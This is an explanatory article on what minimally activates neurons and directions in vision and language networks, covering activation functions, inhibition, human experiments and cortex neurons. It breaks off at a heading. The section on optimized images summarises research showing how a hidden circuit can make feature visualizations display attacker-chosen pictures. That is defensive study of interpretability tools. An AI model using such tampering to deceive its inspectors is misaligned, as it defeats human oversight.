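# What minimally activates units and directions in neural networks

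## What it means for a unit or direction to be minimally active

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its basic object is the unit, one scalar component of a network, such as a neuron or a channel (in an image network, a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions). To explain a unit, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. If the inputs are all pictures of dogs, the unit probably detects dogs.

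The inputs that produce a unit's lowest activations may have something in common, or they may only lack what the highest-activating inputs share. Low activations are harder to interpret than high ones, partly because a unit can reach a low value in several ways and partly because researchers use the word "negative" for several different things.

### Units, directions and the parts of a transformer

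The activations of a layer on one input form a vector, and the set of all possible vectors is the layer's activation space. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, treat individual neurons as the basis vectors of this space and combinations of neurons as other vectors in it. Any such vector is a direction. A direction's activity on an input is the projection of the activations onto it. If the direction $d$ has length one and the activations are $x$, this is the dot product $x \cdot d$. A single neuron is the special case in which $d$ picks out one coordinate.

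Directions matter because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To get cleaner pieces they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a dictionary that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called latents:

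$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the latent is, $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, and the $b$ terms are constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the latent's activation is never negative. Because training pushes the latents to be sparse, each one is exactly zero on most inputs, and all of those inputs tie for the minimum. Ranking them requires using either the weighted sum inside the ReLU or the projection of $x$ onto $d_i$, both of which still vary across the tied inputs.

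Most language models today are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in terms of its residual stream, a vector at each token position that is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention heads move information from one position's stream to another's. MLP layers alternate with the attention layers and are made of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of its own output vector back to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, which the softmax function converts into probabilities.

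Since heads and neurons only ever add to the stream, a component that removes something must add a vector that points the other way. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. These neurons may delete information that earlier layers have written.

A neuron's pre-activation is the weighted sum before the nonlinear function, and its activation is the value it outputs afterwards. A maximizing or minimizing input makes a chosen quantity as high or as low as possible, whether researchers find that input in a dataset or construct it by optimization. Choosing the pre-activation or the activation as that quantity rarely makes a difference for maximizing inputs, but it matters a great deal for minimizing ones.

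### Why explanations start from the top

The optimization approach goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009). It starts from an image, computes how the unit's activation would change with each pixel, adjusts the image to raise the activation, and repeats. Without constraints, this tends to produce high-frequency noise, so later versions penalize noise or jitter the image between steps. Olah and colleagues argue that optimization separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause in a dataset. They write that it generally gives "just one extremely positive example", plus a very negative one "if we're creative". Dataset examples have the advantage of showing a whole spectrum of activations.

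Language models later automated the procedure. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, meaning that they accounted for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior according to GPT-4's own scoring. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how the design of such pipelines affects their scores, still generates each explanation from the ten highest-activating sequences and calls that number standard.

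*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) traces the focus on high positive values to networks built with ReLU, where a negative pre-activation has no downstream effect. This focus is reasonable for those networks because a ReLU neuron outputs zero for every input below its threshold, so there is nothing to explain at the low end of its activation, but most current language models use other activation functions.

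### Where activation functions bottom out

Three common activation functions take the pre-activation $x$ and multiply it by a gate between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0)$$

$$\text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

$$\text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. ReLU's gate jumps from 0 to 1 as $x$ passes zero. The other two gates rise smoothly, so they are still partly open when $x$ is slightly negative. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* that GELU, unlike ReLU, can take negative values and is not monotonic, meaning that its output sometimes falls as its input rises.

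This happens because each function multiplies $x$ by a gate that closes as $x$ falls. Just below zero, the gate is still nearly half open, so the product drops as $x$ becomes more negative. Further down, the gate shrinks proportionally faster than $|x|$ grows (for SiLU, roughly like $e^{x}$), so the product climbs back towards zero. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that both functions are negative for every negative input and approach zero as the input goes to $-\infty$, so each reaches its minimum at some negative input.

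*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) gives the derivative of GELU as $\Phi(x) + x\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The second term is negative when $x$ is negative, and it cancels the first at $x \approx -0.752$, where GELU reaches its minimum. *Tempo* (2022) uses this value in a method for saving memory during training. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing et al., 2017) gives the minimum of SiLU as about -0.28, at an input of about -1.28.

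| Function | Lowest output | Pre-activation at the lowest output | Output at -0.5 | Output at -3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | anything at or below 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | -0.170 | -0.752 | -0.154 | -0.004 |
| SiLU | -0.278 | -1.278 | -0.189 | -0.142 |

The input that minimizes a neuron's pre-activation is generally not the input that minimizes its activation. The gap can be large, as in one neuron from *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). (A weight-sparse transformer has mostly zero weights.) On a corpus of simple stories, the neuron's pre-activation has a mean of -2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.1. It is highest, between 3.5 and 3.9, on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", and lowest, between -7.2 and -6.4, mostly on "is" and "are".

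GELU maps a pre-activation of -6.4 to less than a billionth below zero, and the neuron's mean of -2.0 to about -0.046. Its lowest possible output, -0.17, needs a pre-activation near -0.75, which is more than one standard deviation above the neuron's mean. A search for the minimizing input therefore returns "is" and "are" if it uses the pre-activation, and tokens that drive the neuron somewhat more than usual if it uses the activation. The pre-activation result is easier to interpret, but later layers receive only the activation. An "is" at -7 and some other token at -5 have practically the same activation, and both differ from an average token by about 0.05. The weights clearly separate "is" and "are" from the speech verbs, but a further experiment is needed to establish whether the rest of the network uses anything at the bottom of this neuron's range.

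Gated neurons change the picture again. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several MLP layers in which each neuron computes two weighted sums instead of one, and the variant called SwiGLU is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). For a single neuron, Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write it as

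$$\text{SwiGLU}(x_{\text{gate}}, x_{\text{in}}) = \text{SiLU}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}$$

The floor of -0.28 now applies only to the first factor. When $x_{\text{gate}}$ is large and $x_{\text{in}}$ is strongly negative, the product is strongly negative, with no lower limit. The input that minimizes such a neuron will therefore typically have a large $x_{\text{gate}}$, which means the neuron is far from inactive.

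### Undriven or held down

Even a correct list of low-activation inputs leaves something out. Take a neuron whose pre-activation is the sum of what pushes it up (excitation) minus the sum of what pushes it down (inhibition), and compare two inputs:

| | Excitation | Inhibition | Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 3.0 | 3.5 | -0.5 | 0 | -0.15 | -0.19 |
| Input B | 0.1 | 0.6 | -0.5 | 0 | -0.15 | -0.19 |

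The outputs are identical under every function. Input A contains much of what the neuron responds to, but something else in the input cancels it. Input B contains almost none of what the neuron responds to. If the neuron represents a feature, input A would activate that feature, but other active features suppress it by holding it below its threshold. On input B, the feature is absent.

Inputs A and B can't be told apart by their activations or pre-activations, but they can be by the separate terms of the pre-activation sum. They can also be told apart by ablation, which removes or replaces a component's output to measure what depended on it. Ablating everything that inhibits the neuron raises the pre-activation to 3.0 for input A but only to 0.1 for input B. Halving the inhibition is enough to make the neuron clearly active on input A, with a pre-activation of 1.25, while input B's stays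 below zero. A list of top-activating inputs will contain neither input, and a list of bottom-activating inputs mixes inputs like A with inputs like B.

GELU and SiLU lose a little more information. Each function falls to a minimum and then rises, so two different pre-activations can give the same activation. Under GELU, for example, -0.5 and about -1.05 both give -0.154. To save memory, *Tempo*'s method discards the pre-activation and later recovers it from the activation, so it must also store which side of the minimum the pre-activation was on. An interpretability researcher who has saved only activations can't always tell which pre-activation produced them.

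### Four things called negative

A unit has a negative activation on a given input when the value it passes on is below zero. Negative values are always close to zero with GELU or SiLU, but can be any size with SwiGLU.

A unit's negative output weight is the same on every input. It means the unit's output vector points away from some target, such as the direction that raises a given token's logit. The effect on the target is the product of the weight and the activation. With an output weight of -0.5, an activation of 2 lowers the target by 1, and an activation of -0.1 raises it by 0.05. In ReLU-like networks, most decreases in a target therefore come from strongly active units. In gated neurons, even the sign of the activation is partly a convention. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both the linear input weights and the output weights leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged,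 although it makes every positive activation negative.

Edges between features can also be negative. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced the attribution graph, which maps a model's computation on one prompt. The features are its nodes, and the sign of each edge shows whether one feature raised or lowered another. The package *circuit-tracer* computes these edges as the direct effect of each non-zero feature on every other feature and on the output logits. An edge combines weights with activations, so the same two features can have a strong negative edge on one prompt and no edge on the next. A feature at zero has no outgoing edges, so a negative edge is evidence that an active feature lowered another.

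The negative end of a direction is the set of inputs with the lowest projection onto it. Which end counts as negative is often arbitrary, because if $d$ is a direction then so is $-d$. The inputs at the negative end may contain a feature of their own, in which case the network has stored two antipodal features, meaning features represented by nearly opposite directions. Or they may share only the absence of whatever lies at the positive end. We can't tell which from the geometry alone. Zero isn't a natural dividing line either, because subtracting the average activation from every vector, a common first step in analysis, moves it.

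### Why "inhibitory" needs a target and a baseline

A component is excitatory or inhibitory when it raises or lowers something. In a language model that something is usually the prediction of a token, and here the final step of the computation makes signs ambiguous. Softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant $t$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^t$. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, all with logit 1, so that each has probability one third. One component raises the first token's logit by 2, giving (3, 1, 1). Another lowers the other two logits by 2, giving (1, -1, -1). Both results give the first token a probability of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. The two components therefore have the same effect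 on the probabilities, even though the first looks purely excitatory and the second purely inhibitory when judged by the logits they change.

The constant can differ between inputs. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier with an added connection that multiplies the activations at a corner position of the last pooling layer by ten and adds the result to every class's logit. This connection does not change the classifier's probabilities on any image, but attributions computed on the logits now assign importance to a corner of the image that has no effect on the answer.

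*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, proposes one fix, which is to subtract the mean contribution to all classes from each contribution. In the example with three tokens, the contributions (2, 0, 0) and (0, -2, -2) both become (1.33, -0.67, -0.67), which correctly removes the difference between the two components. Other comparisons than the mean over the whole vocabulary are possible, and a researcher who wants to know why a model predicted one name rather than another will do better to compare the logits of those two names.

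The same ambiguity affects optimization. Olah and colleagues found that images optimized for a class's logit looked better than images optimized for its probability, since the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the alternatives unlikely, though they allow that softmax may just be hard to optimize through. Measuring a single logit also misses some effects, because a component can lower a token's probability by raising a rival's logit without changing the token's own. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), whose attribution method stops at the logits, says that the method misses suppressive mechanisms. Its example is a group of negative heads, which are attention heads whose direct effect lowers the logit of the answer under study.

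Measuring a component's effect also requires a baseline for its own output. Suppose a unit adds its activation directly to a token's logit, contributing 1.0 on average but only 0.4 on some input. Setting the unit to zero lowers the logit by 0.4, so the unit is excitatory relative to zero. Replacing its output with its average raises the logit by 0.6, so on this input the unit is inhibitory relative to its average. The measured effect of a minimally active unit therefore depends on the baseline. If its activation is exactly zero, it has no direct effect relative to a zero baseline, but relative to its average, it lowers every target it normally raises.

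## Images that suppress units in vision networks

Image classifiers are a convenient place to study the low end of a unit's range, because researchers can look at whatever drives the unit down. One way to find such an image is to run the optimization procedure with its sign flipped, so that each step of size $\eta$ moves the image $x$ against the gradient of the pre-activation $z_j$:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\, \nabla_x z_j(x)$$

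Images that minimize a unit's activation need the same protection against high-frequency noise as images that maximize it. *Feature Visualization* optimized each image for 2,560 steps and slightly shifted, scaled and rotated it at every step, so that a pattern survived only if its effect on the unit didn't depend on exact pixel positions. For a whole channel, researchers usually minimize the average activation over all positions in the image.

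The alternative is to run a dataset through the network, sort the images by pre-activation and look at the bottom of the list.

The 2017 article introduced negative examples in its discussion of diversity. A single maximizing image can mislead because it shows only one facet of what a unit responds to, and a minimizing image adds the other end of the range. The article didn't discuss what the negative images meant or whether the network used the patterns in them.

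### Why the ranking has to come before ReLU

After ReLU, many images tie at zero at the bottom of a dataset ranking, so any set of "least activating" images would be an arbitrary draw from them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found an extreme case in ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. In that network, 156 channels output zero on all of the more than one million training images in ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs, so every image ties.

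*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured activations before ReLU in the classifier InceptionV1. It averaged each channel over all positions and ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by that average. The lowest-ranked photographs had negative averages, and optimized images generally reached values about ten times as extreme as photographs did.

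Ranking by pre-activation breaks ties among images with zero activation, but ReLU then discards the negative values that separate them. It is therefore an open question whether the lowest-ranked image explains anything about the network, and two research groups have answered it differently.

### Maximally tense images

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha et al., 2024) argues that the lowest-ranked images are the wrong ones for studying inhibition. A slight majority of the weights in ImageNet classifiers are negative, so inhibition is common. But training can't have produced those weights to make a feature strongly negative on some images, because slightly and strongly negative values both become zero. A negative weight changes the output only when something else in the image would otherwise have pushed the feature above its threshold.

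They also found that minimizing images are often hard to relate to maximizing ones. In InceptionV1's first layer, however, the two are nearly the same picture with the colors reversed, such as orange above black and black above orange. This is expected because a first-layer channel computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$ of pixel values. If we measure those values from mid-gray, the patch of a given contrast that maximizes the sum is proportional to $w$, and the one that minimizes it is proportional to $-w$. Later layers aren't linear in the pixels, and the pairing of minimizing and maximizing images there looks arbitrary.

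Hamblin and colleagues tested this impression on 48 people. Each participant saw six image crops that strongly activated a feature, followed by nine new crops: one more strong activator, the least activating crop in the dataset, and seven distractors. They had to pick out the strong activator and then the least activating crop. People found the strong activator easily in the early, middle and late layers, but they were significantly better at finding the least activating crop in the early layer than in the middle or late one. This shows that people can't deduce what suppresses a late feature from what excites it. The suppressing images could still have content, since a feature could inhibit many different things and the maximizing images don't indicate which.

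Their alternative is the maximally tense image, one that strongly excites and strongly inhibits a feature at the same time. To find such images they estimate what each unit in an earlier layer contributed to the feature. If $f(x)$ is the feature's pre-activation and $h$ is the vector of activations in the earlier layer, the contributions are

$$S = \nabla_h f(x) \odot h$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Adding up the positive entries gives the total excitation $E^+$, and adding up the sizes of the negative entries gives the total inhibition $E^-$. The method relies on $f(x)$ being close to $E^+ - E^-$. For 20 class logits, the sum of the contributions correlated almost perfectly with the logit when the researchers measured it from most hidden layers. The correlation deteriorated when they measured from the pixels or from very early layers, and also in networks with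 batch normalization, which rescales activations between layers.

They then plotted $E^+$ against $E^-$ for a unit in InceptionV1 that earlier researchers had identified as a curve detector:

| Excitation | Inhibition | What the image region shows |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | A curve in the unit's preferred orientation |
| Low | High | A curve in the opposing orientation |
| Low | Low | A plain patch of color |
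| High | High | A maximally tense image |

The activation alone wouldn't distinguish the plain patches from the tense images, because both can produce values near zero. In the earlier example of two inputs with the same pre-activation, the plain patches correspond to the undriven input and the tense images to the held-down one.

Some of the tense images are easy to read, because they contain an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another. In others, the excitation and the inhibition come from the same place, through different channels, so a heatmap that marks the important regions only points to one spot twice. For these, Hamblin and colleagues developed attribution inversions. They split $S$ into its positive part $S^+$ and the sizes of its negative part $S^-$, and optimize one new image for each. For the excitatory part they look for the image that maximizes

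$$\frac{(h(x) \cdot S^+)^{p+1}}{(\lVert h(x) \rVert\, \lVert S^+ \rVert)^p}$$

The objective is the dot product of $h(x)$ and $S^+$ multiplied by a power of the cosine of the angle between them. The dot product alone would be high for an image that activates the layer strongly in almost any direction, and the cosine alone could be high for a very faint image. The result is two pictures, one showing what in the tense image excites the feature and the other showing what inhibits it. As a check, the researchers ran the inversions for 20 units in each of five layers. Optimizing toward $S^+$ raised the target feature's activation, and optimizing toward $S^-$ lowered it.

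A second tool, the attribution atlas, takes the 10,000 images with the largest contributions out of 100,000, arranges them on a map so that images with similar contributions lie close together, and draws an inversion for each region. The atlas can be more informative than a minimizing image, as one InceptionV1 unit shows. The unit's minimizing image shows coarse, low-frequency patterns, which suggests that the unit exists partly to respond negatively to them. On the atlas, the inhibition matters where those patterns occur together with something that excites the unit, and there it keeps the unit's response moderate.

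Hamblin and colleagues also identify a serious problem with their method. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. An unrelated feature then excites the target slightly through the overlap, and negative weights cancel the excitation. The image looks tense even though it contains nothing related to the target feature. They reproduced this in toy networks that compute the absolute values of six inputs. With 12 hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output, but with fewer, inputs both excited and inhibited unrelated outputs.

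InceptionV1 shows signs of the same thing. Among 20 randomly chosen units per layer, nearly every unit had its own maximizing images, but units in deeper layers increasingly shared their minimizing images. Some images, such as those of a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle, were among the 100 most suppressive for at least 15 of the 20 units. It's unlikely that suppression by the same bird image serves a function for each of so many units. In early layers, a minimizing image is fairly good evidence of functional inhibition, while in deep layers it may be a by-product of how the network represents many features in the same space.

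### Encoded absences

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, defend the minimizing image. They start from a concept, which they define as any family of input patterns that affect a neuron in the same way, and ask what happens when someone adds it to an image. Let $C = 1$ if the concept is present in an image that is otherwise $x$, and $C = 0$ if it isn't. Neuron $j$ encodes the absence of the concept in that context if

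$$f_j([x, C = 1]) < f_j([x, C = 0])$$

The definition is causal, so adding the concept has to lower the activation. It isn't enough that the two rarely occur together. The simplest neuron that meets the definition has a negative weight from a detector of the concept. It also has positive input, such as from another concept or a constant bias, that keeps it active when the concept is missing.

The first example from Hesse and colleagues comes from the fruit fly, which has neurons that respond to motion in one direction and are inhibited by motion in the opposite direction. This inhibition lets the fly distinguish an approaching predator, which produces motion in several directions at once, from something that only moves sideways. Hesse and colleagues built a small network by hand to make the same distinction from two video frames. Its first layer detects left-to-right and right-to-left motion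 separately. One output subtracts the right-to-left signal from the left-to-right signal, and the other averages the two.

They then tried to explain the subtracting output with standard methods. An attribution map, which scores each pixel by its contribution to an output, highlighted the left-to-right motion in a left-to-right video. The most activating patch also showed left-to-right motion. Both results are correct, but they would be the same for a neuron that ignores right-to-left motion.

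This failure is general because an attribution map can only score things that are in the image, and images of a class rarely contain the features whose absence identifies that class. If a network recognizes Irish setters partly by the lack of spaniel features, a map computed on a photograph of a setter has no spaniel features to mark. Maximizing images also leave out these features, since the search that produces the images removes whatever inhibits the neuron.

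Hesse and colleagues make one change to each method. First, they compute the attribution for a class on images of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. On a photograph of a spaniel, for example, negative scores in the map for "Irish setter" can show which parts of the spaniel are evidence against that class. Second, they minimize the pre-activation as well as maximizing it. In the motion network, both changes revealed the right-to-left motion. For the averaging output, the least activating patch had an activation of zero, which correctly indicates that nothing inhibits that output. Both changes use existing algorithms, but the claim that an explanation is incomplete without them is new.

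A small network trained to decide whether an image contained a green pixel gave the same result. Its output for "no green pixel" learned a negative connection from the green detector, as expected. Unexpectedly, its output for "green pixel" also learned a negative connection from red pixels, which carried no information about the answer, so a network can evidently encode an absence that is irrelevant to its task.

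For full-sized classifiers, the researchers took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the classification step, and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. The patches were crops of real photographs, so this test doesn't depend on optimized images. The table gives the average activation afterwards for two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16:

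| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | -0.14 | -0.18 | -0.24 | -0.17 |

The ViT figures use the lowest value at any position instead of the average over positions, so they aren't comparable with the other two rows. In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches lowered the activation much more than random patches did. An older method that describes neurons with logical formulas, including "not", did no better than chance here. Pasting in the concepts it had marked with "not" gave activations of 2.51 in VGG19, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same channels.

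The difference between least activating and random patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most units encode absences. This is true by their definition, but the result is weaker than it may sound. The averages for the convolutional networks were computed before ReLU, which is why VGG19's can fall as low as -0.38 with larger patches. ReLU then acts on each position separately. A very negative corner can lower the average even if the rest of the image activates the channel as before, and later layers would receive the corner as a zero. Some of the drop in the table therefore probably doesn't reach later layers.

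Measuring changes in the network's predictions avoids this problem. For each correctly classified image, the researchers found the ResNet-50 channel that mattered most to the prediction and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the image's border. The prediction changed for 84% of images, against 8% with random patches. Most of that gap can't be attributed to inhibition, because a patch that shows a different animal is also evidence for that animal. When the researchers allowed the patches only to lower activations, the prediction changed for 8.2% of images, against 3.5% with random patches. This real but fairly small effect is the fairest estimate of what suppression does by itself, though a conservative one because the patches came from a single channel.

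In the three examples that Hesse and colleagues show, a channel that responds to one class is suppressed by patches from a similar class. For example, patches of Leonbergers suppress a channel that responds to Border Collies, another dog breed. This would make sense for a classifier that has to separate a thousand categories, many of them alike. Hamblin and colleagues found the pairing of maximizing and minimizing images arbitrary in late layers, but the two studies selected their examples differently. Hamblin and colleagues drew features at random, while Hesse and colleagues chose channels that mattered for a particular class, took the maximizing patches only from that class, and hand-picked three of the eight lowest-activating patches for each display. The full sets of eight are more mixed. Competition between similar classes is a plausible explanation for some channels, but nobody has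 yet counted how many.

In a public dataset of skin lesion photographs, colorful patches often appear next to benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by making a version of the dataset in which every benign training image had a patch and no malignant one did. The usual correction penalizes the network during training if the patch raises the "benign" score. Their correction also penalizes it if the patch lowers the "malignant" score.

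| Correction | Accuracy with no patches | Accuracy with patches on the malignant images only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence of the patch | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The researchers' correction seems to have removed only part of the bias. With patches on the malignant images, the corrected network recognized just 43% of them (last column), up from 17% with the usual correction. The researchers concluded that the bias was gone because a network trained on images without patches also scored 0.81. The experiment is still good evidence that a network can keep a shortcut by relying on something's absence after training has discouraged it from relying on its presence.

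Non-target attribution roughly doubled the computation needed for training, even with only two classes, and the computation grows with the number of classes. Negative scores in an attribution map can also be noise. Adding a concept to a photograph or removing it always changes something else, so every test of the definition is approximate.

### What people learn from minimizing images

Several experiments have measured whether example images help people predict a unit's behavior, and most included minimizing images. Borowski and colleagues designed the standard task. The participant sees nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 on one side of the screen and nine that activate it least on the other. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the activation ranking, and the participant must say which one activates the channel strongly. Random guessing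 would score 50%. Ten people familiar with such networks scored 92% when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were optimized images. With no examples, they scored close to chance.

Some participants said the minimizing images were crucial. If they could see which new photograph resembled the minimizing examples, they could choose the other one. Borowski and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 23 people, that varied the number of examples and whether minimizing images appeared. Accuracy was 73% with a single maximizing photograph and 91% with nine maximizing and nine minimizing photographs. With optimized images, it was 64% and 72%, respectively.

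The second display has both more images and a new kind of image, so those gains could come from either change or both. The experiment also included the two conditions in between, and the researchers report that adding minimizing images and adding more images each tended to help, especially with photographs. This is direct evidence that minimizing images add something to maximizing ones, but the experiment didn't test minimizing images alone.

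The next two studies can't settle how much minimizing images help. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used only maximizing examples. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. They were right about 67% of the time with optimized examples, 66% to 67% with other kinds and 60% with none. The examples helped less than in the earlier study, but the task was also much harder, so the lack of minimizing images may not explain the difference.

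*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) expanded the original task to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every network, however large or modern, and fell steeply when the two new photographs came from less extreme parts of the ranking. Participants saw both minimally and maximally activating examples, so these scores don't show how much each kind contributed.

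A control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) is the closest anyone has come to isolating the effect of the minimizing images. It kept those images but replaced the maximizing ones with photographs from the exact middle of the ranking, which give little information about what the unit detects. If participants had relied only on the maximizing images, their accuracy should have fallen to 50%. Accuracy was 60.0% on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% on the transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials).

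Colin and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the task because a participant can answer correctly by recognizing what the unit doesn't respond to, without any idea of what it does respond to. This shortcut helps more with some networks than with others, enough to change their ranking. In the 2023 data, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 was further above its own baseline. In their replacement tasks, which use no minimizing images, people click on the place in an image where a feature is active or describe the feature in words.

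The same numbers also roughly measure how much people learn from minimizing images, which is a little. They could be too low, because participants who mistook the middle-ranked photographs for genuine examples would have looked for resemblances that weren't there. They could also be slightly too high if people can guess the answer for some units from the two new photographs alone. It would be easy to run an experiment in which participants see only minimizing images as examples and are told so.

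### Whether optimized images can be trusted

In the standard task, people were less accurate with optimized images than with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues give reasons to doubt optimized images altogether. They first showed that tampering with a network can make its optimized images meaningless. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 containing a classifier that distinguished photographs from the images that arise during optimization with 99.49% accuracy. On photographs, a unit in the altered network behaves as before. During optimization, the circuit switches to a different unit, so the optimized image can be any picture the attacker chooses, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

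A second method of tampering relies on optimized images activating units far more than photographs do. The researchers gave each unit in a layer of ResNet-50 an extra term that stays at zero until the unit's activation exceeds anything a photograph can produce. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical optimized images, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Networks that have not been tampered with show related problems. Geirhos and colleagues compared how InceptionV1 processes photographs of a class and images optimized for the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, activations for the photographs and the optimized images differed about as much as activations for photographs of two unrelated classes. They also optimized images for the ResNet-50 channels that never respond to a photograph. These images looked just like those for channels that do respond, so a clear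 optimized image does not prove that the network uses what it shows.

Finally, Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on how well we can predict a function's values from its extremes. Suppose we know which inputs minimize and maximize a function, and its values there. If we guess that its value at another input is the midpoint of those two values, we are wrong by at most half the range. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because functions with the same two extremes can differ too much at other inputs. Nor can any method guarantee to tell whether the value at a new input is closer to the minimum or the maximum. These limits hold for neural networks in general and even for functions that only ever increase with each input.

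The theorem already assumes that we have a minimizing image, so it applies here without adjustment, and having both the minimizing and maximizing images doesn't make the method reliable. However, the theorem only rules out a guarantee, and real units are usually easier to predict than the worst case. After seeing example images that activated a unit strongly and weakly, people could tell which of two extreme photographs activated it strongly 92% of the time. This is close to the task that the theorem shows is impossible in general.

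The experiments by Geirhos and colleagues all used maximizing images. The circuit with the built-in classifier could probably be adapted, because the classifier detects optimized images regardless of whether the optimization raises or lowers the activation. The tampering that relies on very high activations wouldn't work as it stands, because the added term can only raise a unit's value and a minimizing search would move away from it. The comparison of processing paths would need different reference images. A maximizing image can be compared with photographs of the relevant class, but a minimizing image would have to be compared with the photographs that activate the unit least, which Geirhos and colleagues didn't do.

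There are also reasons to trust minimizing images less than maximizing ones. In a ReLU network, pre-activations of -5 and -50 both produce zero, so training never directly rewards or penalizes the difference between them. A search for the lowest possible value spends most of its steps in this negative range. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization once the images matched the activations of photographs, the images hardly resembled meaningful features. The optimized images that people can interpret therefore come from values that photographs don't reach, and at the negative end ReLU sets those values to zero. Photographs with the lowest pre-activations avoid the problem of unnatural inputs, and researchers can test whether they suppress the unit by pasting them into images that activate it.

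## Neurons in the visual cortex that specific features suppress

Biological neurons signal with electrical spikes, so their output, like a ReLU's, can't go below zero. But many neurons in the visual cortex keep firing while the animal looks at a blank gray screen, and an image can lower that baseline rate as well as raise it.

Suppose one neuron has a baseline of 20 spikes per second and another has a baseline of 1, and an image silences both. Experiments typically count spikes over about a tenth of a second, so the first neuron's count drops from an average of two to zero, and the second's from an average of 0.1 to zero. The second drop is nearly undetectable on any single viewing. A neuron therefore needs a raised baseline to signal by firing less as well as by firing more.

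Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, argue that one set of features raises the firing of many visual cortical neurons above baseline and a different set lowers it below. They recorded 453 neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process visual input, and 394 in V4, a later area that responds to shape, color and texture. The recordings in each area came from two macaques.

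### Digital twins

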